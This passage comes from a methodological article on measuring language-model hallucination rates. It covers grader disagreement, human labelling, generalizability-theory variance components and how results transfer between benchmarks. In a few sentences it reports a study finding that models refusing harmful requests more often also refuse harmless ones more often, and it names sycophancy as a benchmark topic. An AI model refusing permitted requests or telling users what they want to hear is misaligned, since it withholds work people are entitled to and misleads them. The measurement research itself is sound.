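| Answers flagged | 75 (23%) | 115 (36%) |
| Flags that matched a human label | 33 of 75 | 46 of 115 |
| Human-labelled cases found | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |

More than half of each grader's flags were false alarms according to the human labels, though some may have been real errors that the annotators overlooked in a long document. The two graders had almost identical macro F1, but their hallucination rates differed by 12 or 13 points on the same answers. An evaluator who publishes a grader's macro F1 should also publish how often the grader raises false alarms and misses errors, because both figures are needed to correct a hallucination rate for the grader's mistakes.

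The grading prompt can matter even more than the choice of grader. For the first version of the task, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on 402 answers. Human raters had labeled about 13% of them unsupported. GPT-4o flagged about 45% of the answers as unsupported with a prompt that had it check its verdicts a second time, and about 1.5% with a prompt adapted from the short-answer test SimpleQA. The researchers chose the best prompt for each grader, so a "grader" in their table is a model together with its prompt.

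Older automatic methods did worse. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hallucination measure, including word overlap with a source, trained classifiers and GPT-4 as a grader. It used four datasets and 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The measures correlated weakly with each other, and only GPT-4 agreed fairly consistently with human labels. Its average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.74, compared with 0.50–0.56 for guessing. A classifier trained on dialogues scored 0.74–0.83 on three sets of dialogues but 0.49–0.53 on two other sets.

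The same study contains a clear case of unequal treatment involving Gemma models, which often declined to answer. A measure of similarity to the source text gave them low scores for this, while GPT-4 and the classifier gave them high ones. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the measures often led to opposite conclusions about these models. This happened because the measures scored declined answers differently, so setting a rule for such answers in advance would have prevented much of the disagreement.

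*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on hard cases, using human-labeled summaries on which popular automatic graders had disagreed. The best grader, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Graders may do better on ordinary summaries, because the researchers left out most of the easy ones.

More recent results are better, though on different material. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of reasoning about long documents, three leading graders agreed with human labels on factual consistency at a Cohen's κ of 0.77–0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Yet in October 2026 graders could still miss nearly a third of hallucinations or wrongly flag more than a quarter of sound answers, as the error rates of pplx and GPT-6 Sol show.

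### Short answers and long ones

A grader has little to decide when the expected answer is short and a key is provided. If the key says "Tommy Morgan", the grader only has to recognize the name. For the FACTS memory task, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader with a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4, and the tested models ranked in the same order under both. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports over 98% agreement between a grader and human evaluators, although on only 50 answers. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), which tests questions about videos, human annotators agreed with the grader 95.8% of the time, but they could see its verdict, which may have raised that figure.

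Even with an answer key, a grader can be more severe than people when answers may be incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions with official answers, the grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader failed an answer that the human raters accepted (10.8% of all answers), often because it was accurate but not specific enough. The grader therefore marked 38% of answers incorrect, compared with 28% for the human raters.

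Graders also have to decide whether a model declined to answer, which affects both the hallucination rate and its denominator. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a grader and a human annotator agreed on this for only 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the grader labeled the reply a refusal.

Long answers require three further steps, and each gives graders another chance to differ.

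The first is splitting the answer into claims. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1868, won two Nobel Prizes." The year should be 1867. A grader that finds three claims (the place, the year and the prizes) reports that 33% are false. A grader that also counts "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie was born" reports 20%. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that scores change with the number of claims, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that trivial claims inflate scores. A grader could also correct the year while splitting the answer and then mark the claim as true.

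Such alterations seem rare with a good splitter. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misrepresented the original answer. That check doesn't test whether another splitter would produce the same number of claims.

The second step is checking each claim against evidence. One grader may search the web while another relies on a fixed set of documents or its own memory. In *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers, the choice of verification method greatly changed the factuality score.

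The third is how claims are counted. If a single false claim makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, the number of trivial claims no longer matters, but small differences in how strict the graders are do matter. Suppose one grader wrongly flags 1% of true claims and another wrongly flags 3%, independently for each claim.

| Flawless answers wrongly flagged | Answers with 20 claims | Answers with 50 claims |
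|---|---|---|
| Grader with 1% false alarms | 18% | 39% |
| Grader with 3% false alarms | 46% | 78% |

The two graders differ by 2 points on a single claim but by 28 points on a 20-claim answer. Both graders score a model that writes 50 claims lower than an equally accurate one that writes 20, but the gap is 21 points with the more lenient grader and 33 with the stricter one, so a difference in severity on single claims becomes an interaction between model and grader.

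### Disagreement between people

Human labels are also measurements, and people disagree about hallucinations. FaithBench's 11 annotators, mostly specialists in the subject, labelled the summaries independently and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Before the discussion, α could be as low as 0. Afterwards, it was 0.75 for telling fully supported summaries from clear, unwelcome hallucinations, and 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included.

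Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues call an addition benign when the passage doesn't support it but it is true and a reader may welcome it. If only unwanted hallucinations count, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain one, as do 44% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Including questionable and benign ones raises the rates to 84% and 62%. Counting the questionable ones moves Claude from fourth place to fifth among ten models, and counting the benign ones as well moves it to seventh. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count questionable and benign hallucinations before comparing graders.

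High agreement can be almost uninformative when errors are rare. If two people each flag a random 5% of claims, they will agree on about 90% of all claims. For *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators reviewed a grader's verdicts on claims and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. But the third annotator agreed with the other two only about as often as chance would predict, given how rarely each of them objected. The paper rightly treats this review as a limited check.

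A grader's measured accuracy also depends on which person supplies the labels. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82% of claims and with another on 94%, although the two annotators labelled different samples. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the paper attributes to the grader's stricter rule about overstatement. When both annotators labelled the same 49 claims, they agreed on 88%.

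People don't necessarily rank models more reliably than automatic graders do. Anand reanalysed SummEval, a set of older machine-written summaries, and compared the variance between systems with the system-by-grader variance, which arises when graders disagree about how systems compare. For each unit of variance between systems, the system-by-grader variance was 0.07–0.13 for language models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. These ratios imply that the reliability of a single grader can be at most about 0.88–0.93, 0.75 and 0.60, respectively. The figures cover one quality of the summaries in one dated task. They also measure only how consistently graders separate systems, so a panel of automatic graders that share a mistake would still score well.

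## How much is left for the model, and do its results transfer to other tests?

The more the tested models differ, the larger their share of the variance. A test will easily distinguish a small model from 2023 from a current leading one, but the same questions and graders may barely distinguish ten current leading models from one another. A published figure for the models' share of the variance therefore depends on which models were tested as well as on the test itself.

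### Similar models leave less to measure

Anand analysed the same question sets twice, first with all the tested systems and then with only ten frontier models, the most capable at the time. The table shows the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between systems.

| Question set | All systems | Ten frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
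| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

The drop that Anand describes as a collapse in discriminating power is sharp only on Anand's own set, which consists of questions on which five trial systems got very different scores. Such questions may mostly separate weak systems from strong ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the share was low from the start and did not fall.

With enough questions, even a share of 2% can support a dependable overall ranking, but neighbouring systems in Anand's top ten differ by only 0.010–0.013 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand estimates that a single grader would put two such neighbours in the wrong order 45–49% of the time, and that three graders would do barely better.

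In the FACTS results, one model accounts for much of the estimated variance between models. The variance component for models is 49 squared percentage points with all 15 models, but 28 without Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest average. The remainder barely changes (113 to 110). Among the nine models ranked fourth to twelfth, whose averages run from 45.9% to 53.6%, the estimated component for models is zero. Picking models because their averages are close exaggerates this effect, but buyers' shortlists often consist of models with similar averages.

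A much larger share comes from *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 study of six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In each trial, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second one exactly. A failure counted as a "reading hallucination", so the study measured errors in copying a supplied word, not false statements of fact. Each model completed 144 trials with all its instructions in one message and another 144 with the task spread over four turns. The variance between models was 1.86 in squared log-odds, out of a total of 5.15, or 36%.

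That 36% isn't comparable with Anand's figures because its total includes only the variance between models and the logistic distribution's fixed variance of 3.29, not the variance from word pairs or interactions. The estimate also comes from only six models, so under the usual normal assumption the share could be from 18% to 77%. The share also depends on the measure. For the same six models, it was 49% for recognizing whether a word came from the user and 4% for rating how closely two words are related.

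The single figure also doesn't show that the larger of two Gemma 3 models did far better in one version of the test and slightly worse in the other. When everything came in one message, Gemma 3 12B failed to repeat 63% of the words and Gemma 3 27B failed to repeat 0%. When the task took four turns, the rates were 10% and 15%. Even a small change in procedure can therefore stop a result from transferring.

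### From interaction to correlation

The variance components also predict how well results on one test will agree with results on another. Suppose many models take two tests, *t* and *u*, drawn at random from the same universe. A model's score on the first is

$$X_{mt}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_t+\nu_{mt}$$

The difficulty of the test, ν_t, shifts every model equally and so has no effect on the correlation. The model effect ν_m appears in both scores. The interactions ν_mt and ν_mu are independent of each other. The covariance between the two sets of scores is therefore σ²ₘ, and each set has variance σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ. If the spread is the same on both tests, the expected correlation is

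$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mt}}$$

This is the generalizability coefficient for an evaluation with one test. In the earlier example of three models and two formats, the changed-order results had components of 50 for models and 50 for the interaction. The formula gives 0.5, which matches the correlation between the two columns of that table.

*AI Cartography* (2026) estimates how reliably an average over six benchmarks ranks models. It counts every interaction with the benchmark as error, because an interaction can move a model up on one benchmark and down on another. In Gringras's G-study of safety tests, the model × benchmark interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The coefficient was 0.25 with four benchmarks and 0.58 when the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was left out. Both intervals include zero, so the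 study can't settle how well safety results transfer, but it does show that leaving out one benchmark can change the estimate.

### What one FACTS score predicts about another

Cheng and colleagues don't report correlations between the four FACTS tasks, so the ones in the table below are calculated from their table of accuracies. The table below also gives, for each pair of tasks, the share of the 105 pairs of models that rank in the same order on both, which would be 50% by chance.

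| Tasks | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order | Correlation without Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and image | 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.82 | 71% | 0.45 |
| Memory and search | 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.81 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Document and image | 0.44 | −0.09 to 0.78 | 70% | 0.38 |
| Memory and document | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.72 | 59% | 0.22 |
| Document and search | 0.18 | −0.37 to 0.63 | 54% | 0.01 |
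| Search and image | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.57 | 46% | −0.14 |

The average correlation is 0.34. The formula gives 0.30, and the small difference arises because the tasks spread the models unequally.

Fifteen models are very few for estimating a correlation, and only one interval excludes zero, by a small margin. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the intervals treat the models as independent, when all 15 come from four companies and models from the same company have much in common. The results also depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which came first both from memory and with search. Without it, the correlation between those two tasks falls from 0.50 to 0.27. We can't tell from these data which pairs of tasks are most closely related, but they make it unlikely that all four tasks rank these models in nearly the same order.

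A correlation of 0.33 is almost useless for predicting a score. If a new model answers 60% of the memory questions correctly, 20 points above average, the best prediction of its accuracy on documents is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 90%. For a model we knew nothing about, the prediction would be 56%, with an interval from 27% to 84%. The memory score moves the prediction by 4 points and doesn't narrow the interval.

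Averaging several tests helps, up to a point. If all tests correlate equally at r, an average over *n* of them correlates with a further test at

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,r}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

If scores on two tests correlate at r = 0.34, a model's average score over three tests correlates at 0.45 with its score on a new test. This correlation approaches √0.34, or 0.58, as the number of tests *n* grows, so even a perfect measure of general factual reliability would leave about two thirds of the variance on the next test unexplained. Someone choosing a model for a particular use is likely to learn more from a test that closely resembles that use than from a broad leaderboard.

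### The common factor in capability benchmarks

Results on tests of general capability agree much more closely. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. A single component, a weighted sum of the 12 scores, captured 79% of their variance.

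Other studies have found the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explains 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The second study also uses data from Artificial Analysis, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

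These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first component holds (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance, so its share is always at least 1/*k*. The first component of the four FACTS tasks holds 51% of their variance, but it would hold 25% even if the tasks were uncorrelated. Average correlations are easier to compare. They are 0.79 in Zhu's data, 0.34 in FACTS, and about 0.88 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* if its five benchmarks correlate equally.

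The choice of models may partly explain why factual reliability appears to transfer so much less than capability. The FACTS models are all commercial models of roughly one generation, while capability studies usually cover a wider range. If the universe scores of the FACTS models were three times as spread out, the expected correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.80, about the level in Zhu's data. This assumes that the interaction would stay the same, and nobody knows whether it would.

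Release dates matter for the same reason. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for the reduction is −5 to 33 points. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely by something that tracks release date. Benchmarks are therefore likely to agree less when the models being compared were released in the same month.

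One of Zhu's 12 benchmarks penalizes hallucinations, and it also correlates positively with all the others, which is some evidence that factual reliability partly reflects the common factor. But only 11 of the 66 pairs of benchmarks include it, so its correlations could be much weaker than the average of 0.79. A score that rewards correct answers and penalizes false ones also measures knowledge, which a hallucination rate may not.

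### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers meant to measure, though none of these concepts was hallucination. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a concept or when they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model.

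Sharing a concept and sharing a format both raised the correlation, but format raised it by twice as much (0.275 compared with 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. A high correlation between two hallucination benchmarks might therefore come partly from their graders. In Anand's data, for example, answer length explains 13–17% of the variance between systems on the three established question sets. If the graders of two tests favor long answers, both tests will give wordy models higher scores, whether or not those models are accurate.

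A benchmark also may not measure what its name suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias, gives a short story and asks a question the story doesn't answer, such as which of two people is strong. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ follows results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it follows results on other bias benchmarks. They suggest that a model can fail such a question through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. A hallucination benchmark with difficult multi-step questions could have the same problem.

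### Predicting single answers

Other research predicts which questions a model will get right. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) labelled each question in three mathematics benchmarks with the abilities it requires, chosen from a list of 35 that includes algebra and multi-step problem solving. They estimated how strong 41 models were in each ability on one benchmark, then used those estimates to predict the models' answers on another.

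The paper measures success by AUC, the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of a correct answer than a question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The abstract reports an AUC across benchmarks of 0.77–0.86, but the results section reports 0.77–0.81. Either range shows that some predictive power carries over from one mathematics test to another.

The AUC doesn't show that the ranking of models carries over, because Zhang and colleagues calculate it across questions, separately for each model. Questions that require demanding abilities are probably harder for all 41 models, and a method that had learned only this could still get a good AUC. Comparing the method's predictions with ones based on the average model's abilities would show how much the individual profiles add. The models' estimated abilities had a median rank correlation of 0.66 between benchmarks,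 which is better evidence for transfer.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts results on one benchmark from another. The paper gives each model a single ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and in the simplest version the probability of a correct answer depends only on θ − z. It takes the ability from the first benchmark and the difficulties from the second, and it limits this method to benchmarks with the same measurement objective. Three algebra tests plausibly meet that condition, but the low correlations in FACTS make it doubtful that tests of factual reliability do.

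### Why factual reliability may transfer less

A hallucination rate combines at least two traits. Let K be the share of questions a model can answer correctly, and D the share of the remaining questions that it declines. Its hallucination rate over all questions is

$$H=(1-K)(1-D)$$

Access to sources raises K by different amounts for different models. The two invented models below differ in both traits. Each model declines at the same rate in both tests when it doesn't know the answer.

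| | Declines when it doesn't know | Knows from memory | Rate from memory | Knows with search | Rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 48% | 90% | 8% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 32% | 70% | 12% |

A ranking by hallucination rate can fail to transfer between tests even when the models' knowledge and caution transfer perfectly. Suppose Model A knows more in both tests and Model B is more cautious in both. When they answer from memory, both lack many answers, so caution matters most and B hallucinates less. With search, A hallucinates less because it rarely lacks an answer and so has few opportunities to make one up.

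Real models combine these traits in different ways. Jackson and colleagues compared models' net scores on AA-Omniscience with their scores on a general index of capability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but had high hallucination rates and poor net scores, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on facts than several more capable models. Jackson and colleagues conclude that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate. However, they don't report a correlation, and a few exceptions like these could occur even if it were fairly strong.

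The FACTS image task gives a rough test of the idea, because Cheng and colleagues report separately how often answers covered the essential facts and how often they were free of contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but 41% of its answers contained a contradiction, compared with 35% for GPT-5 mini. Across the 15 models, the share of answers without contradictions correlates at 0.34 with accuracy from memory, 0.28 with accuracy on documents and −0.06 with accuracy when using search. The corresponding correlations for image accuracy are higher, at 0.53, 0.44 and 0.08. Avoiding false claims seems to transfer less than accuracy does, though with 15 models these differences could easily be due to chance.

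Safety tests also suggest that caution is less consistent across benchmarks than capability. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks ranked models consistently, whereas correlations between refusal benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Declining a question for lack of knowledge is a different behavior, but it involves a similar trade-off, and developers may balance it differently for different kinds of request.

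### Ranks on other hallucination tests

Rankings agree better when two hallucination tests resemble each other. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares its newly generated questions with the hallucination tests on the aiXamine leaderboard. Of 190 pairs of models, 77.9% ranked in the same order on both, compared with an average of 60% between the FACTS tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, 77.9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77.

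Both sides of that comparison are factual questions, and the models declined only 2.3% of the *SSP-Bench* questions on average, so caution could hardly affect the ranking. The ranking was nearly the same whether declined questions were counted as free of hallucination or left out of the score. The result is good evidence that knowledge transfers between sets of factual questions, but it provides little evidence about a test where some models decline half the questions.

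Models' results seem to transfer much better between similar tests. The correlation was 0.991 between the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience, which have the same format and authorship. It was about 0.77 between the two sets of factual questions in *SSP-Bench* and 0.34 between FACTS tasks that differ in almost everything. Differences between the tests may not explain the whole decline, because the studies also used different models, and the 86 in the first comparison are probably the most varied.

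### Rates and real use

Two tests can correlate highly and still give the same model different rates, because correlation ignores any difference in difficulty that shifts every model's rate. To convert a rate from one test to the other, an evaluator needs results from several models on both tests. The evaluator then knows the difference between the tests, and only the interaction remains as error.

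Real use can be treated as one more test. If a company's questions resemble those in the universe of generalization, the formulas above predict how well a benchmark will rank models for that company. If its employees hold long conversations about internal files and no test in the universe did anything similar, the components can't be used to predict this. Zhu makes a related point that agreement within a capability leaderboard doesn't show whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. A company can check by having people mark a random sample of real answers from several models and comparing the resulting ranking with the benchmark's. With three or four models the comparison will be very rough, for the same reason that 15 are too few in FACTS.

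### Do improvements transfer?

Correlations between models don't show whether an improvement to one model will carry over to other tests. Suppose the developer of model A trains it to decline 60% of the questions it can't answer, up from 20%. When the model answers from memory, its hallucination rate falls from 48% to 24%. With search, the rate falls only from 8% to 4%, and on a multiple-choice test with no option to decline, it doesn't change.

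Retrieval has a different pattern. Giving A a search tool reduces its rate from 48% to 8% on questions it would otherwise answer from memory, but should make little difference when the user has already supplied a document with all the necessary facts. In both cases, the gain on one test does not indicate the gain on another, so a developer who reports a reduction in hallucinations should measure it separately in each format the claim covers.

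Successive versions of real models improve unevenly as well. The table shows the change in FACTS accuracy, in percentage points, from one version to the next.

| | Memory | Search | Document | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | +13.2 | +19.9 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus | −2.6 | +8.2 | +7.3 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −12.6 | −15.3 | −19.6 | −2.3 |

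The published intervals imply a margin of about 3 to 4 points for most of these changes and 5 for images. Gemini's gains in answering from memory and with search are therefore real, and its loss on documents probably is too. New versions differ from old ones in many ways, and the models may have run at different reasoning settings, so the table can't show what caused any of the changes. Still, a company that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize documents would have been wrong to infer from the gains on the other two tasks that the model's successor would make fewer errors.

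## How many formats, questions, wordings and graders does a dependable result need?

If models' results transfer poorly between formats, a test in one format can't show which model is more reliable in general, however many questions it has. But a typical benchmark has one format, one prompt, one grader and thousands of questions. A D-study can show whether a different design would do better before anyone runs it.

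### Relative and absolute error

Each variance component is divided by the number of conditions in the average. Suppose a model's rate is an average over $n_f$ formats, $n_q$ questions, $n_w$ wordings and $n_g$ graders, the same ones for every model, and that each model gives $N$ answers in total. The relative error variance, which affects comparisons between models, is

$$
\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{mf}}{n_f}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mq}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mw}}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{N}
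$$

The absolute error variance, which affects the rate itself, also includes the shifts that all models share:

$$
\sigma^2_\Delta=\sigma^2_\delta+\frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{n_f}+\frac{\sigma^2_{q}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_{g}}{n_g}
$$

As before, Eρ² is σ²ₘ/(σ²ₘ + σ²_δ), and Φ has σ²_Δ in place of σ²_δ.

The last term of the relative error is valid only if everything in the remainder varies from answer to answer. If a grader were lenient towards one model only in long answers, that interaction between model, format and grader would need its own term, divided by $n_f n_g$, and adding questions would not reduce it.

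The difference between two models' rates has an error variance of 2σ²_δ, because each rate has its own error. The **smallest detectable difference** is therefore

$$
1.96\times\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_\delta}
$$

If two models are equally reliable, the observed difference between them will exceed the smallest detectable difference only 5% of the time. Anand prefers this measure to Eρ² because it doesn't depend on the variance between models, which is the hardest component to estimate. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% either way, while the variance between models was uncertain by more than 100%.

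The name is a slight overstatement, because if two models truly differ by exactly this amount, a test will show a significant difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

Anand also compared this threshold with published improvements. On MT-Bench with its usual 80 questions and one grader, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand could recover were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The threshold is based on all nine graders in the panel, including the weak ones, and applies to the claim that any acceptable grader would confirm the improvement. Researchers who claim an improvement only according to their own grader could detect a smaller one.

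### An example with five sources

In this invented example, models give false answers to an average of 30% of all questions. An answer scores 100 if it is false and 0 otherwise, so single answers have a variance of 30 × 70 = 2,100 squared percentage points. The wordings are instruction templates that work in every format, and each grader marks answers in every format.

| Source | Main effect | Interaction with the model |
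|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | – |
| Format | 220 | 110 |
| Question | 400 | 300 |
| Wording | 2 | 4 |
| Grader | 15 | 12 |
| Remainder | 987 | – |

The model component of 50 means that the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. Two models picked at random differ by about 8 points on average.

With one format, 1,000 questions, one wording and one grader, the relative error variance is

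$$
\sigma^2_\delta=110+\frac{300}{1000}+4+12+\frac{987}{1000}=127.3
\qquad
E\rho^2=\frac{50}{50+127.3}=0.28
$$

Adding questions can reduce only two of the terms, which add up to just 1.3. The table compares this design with three others when the claim is meant to hold for other formats, wordings and graders too.

| Formats | Questions | Wordings | Graders | Eρ² | Φ | Smallest detectable difference |
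|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 31 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 31 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 19 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 16 points |

Adding 9,000 questions does not visibly raise Eρ². Using four formats nearly doubles it and requires no extra answers, because the 1,000 questions are split among the formats, 250 to each. The questions can be split among the four wordings in the same way. Only the extra graders add calls, because all three grade every answer.

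Even the last design falls well short of 0.8, a common target for Eρ². Reaching it would take about 18 formats with four wordings and three graders, and few evaluators could name 18 distinct formats for a factual question. The components are invented, but the two that matter most are close to the FACTS estimates, which were 49 for models and 113 for the remainder. A test of ordinary size may be too small to produce a general ranking of factual reliability.

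### Limiting the claim to one format

Many users don't need a general ranking. A company whose product gives only short answers can treat format as fixed, and the first design in the table then has an Eρ² of 0.90.

Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, explain why. A model's universe score is now its average over the fixed conditions alone, so the interaction moves from the error to the signal:

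$$
\sigma^2_\tau=\sigma^2_m+\frac{\sigma^2_{mf}}{n_f}=50+110=160
\qquad
E\rho^2=\frac{160}{160+17.3}=0.90
$$

The absolute error also no longer includes the main effect of format. The same 1,000 answers per model can support several claims, depending on which facets are fixed.

| The ranking should also hold for other | Signal | Relative error | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| formats, wordings, graders and questions | 50 | 127.3 | 0.28 |
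| wordings, graders and questions | 160 | 17.3 | 0.90 |
| wordings and questions | 172 | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| questions only | 176 | 1.3 | 0.99 |

Signal and error always add up to 177.3 because the data don't change. A coefficient of 0.90 for short answers is valid for short answers, but it would be a mistake to cite it for a model that will summarize contracts.

The figure in the bottom row is misleading, and it is the one an evaluator gets by default. NCME describes "the problem of one", Brennan's name for a study with a single condition of some facet. With one format, one wording and one grader, the analysis can't separate a model's general reliability from how it happens to perform under those three conditions, so it counts all 176 units as differences between models. The evaluator would report a reliability of 0.99 for a test whose reliability is 0.28 for the broadest claim.

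Researchers can disagree about whether a facet is fixed. Huebner and colleagues discuss ratings of 419 texts by schoolchildren on eight scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. A researcher concerned only with teaching children to write in their first language could treat the eight scales as fixed. For writing in general, they look more like a sample, since second-language teachers would probably choose other scales, with more on grammar. Formats can likewise be treated as fixed or as a sample. An evaluator who can't decide should publish both coefficients, each with the claim it supports.

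### The margin around a single rate

Suppose a buyer wants to know one model's hallucination rate in the one format, and doesn't care how other models rank. The absolute error variance is then

$$
\sigma^2_\Delta=\frac{400+300+987}{1000}+(2+4)+(15+12)=34.7
$$

The total error variance is 34.7, and its square root is 5.9, so the 95% margin is about ±11.5 points. The usual calculation, which counts only the error from sampling questions, gives 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/1000), or ±2.8 points. Most of the difference comes from the grader, which contributes 27 of the 34.7. If the claim also covers other formats, the margin grows to ±37 points, and the rate is nearly useless as an estimate of general reliability.

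Adding questions narrows the usual 95% interval but doesn't reduce the errors from the grader and wording. With these variance components and normally distributed errors, the interval would contain the model's universe score about 80% of the time with 100 questions, 37% with 1,000 and 12% with 10,000.

Messing found the same pattern, though much milder, in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. Three language models graded the same pairs of replies, each using five wordings of the grading prompt. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth and checked how often an interval from a single combination contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons per sample but fell to 78% with 2,000. Intervals that included the variance due to graders and wordings stayed at or above 95%. They were wider than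 needed to cover that average because they also allowed for graders other than these three.

Some published intervals are narrower still because they include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. For example, the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

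Treating reruns as new questions causes a related mistake. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling each model's 495 results gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

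### Reruns, questions or graders?

Several D-studies compare ways of spending the same effort. None concerns hallucination rates directly, but they agree fairly well about reruns.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* projects these coefficients from its simulated ratings.

| Grading prompts | Graders | Runs | Calls per response | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
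| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Five runs cost more than two prompts with two graders and improve the scores far less. If the three graders are fixed, the 0.93 rises to 0.98. The data were generated from components chosen for the tutorial, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about real graders.

Real data show a similar pattern for reruns. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of reruns would narrow a model's interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of problems, so there was little variation for reruns to average out. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and reruns would help more where answers vary more.

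For factual questions that require a search tool, the closest evidence comes from *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026). It compared two ways of planning searches, one that takes earlier results into account and one that doesn't, by their difference in F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Three designs used almost the same number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

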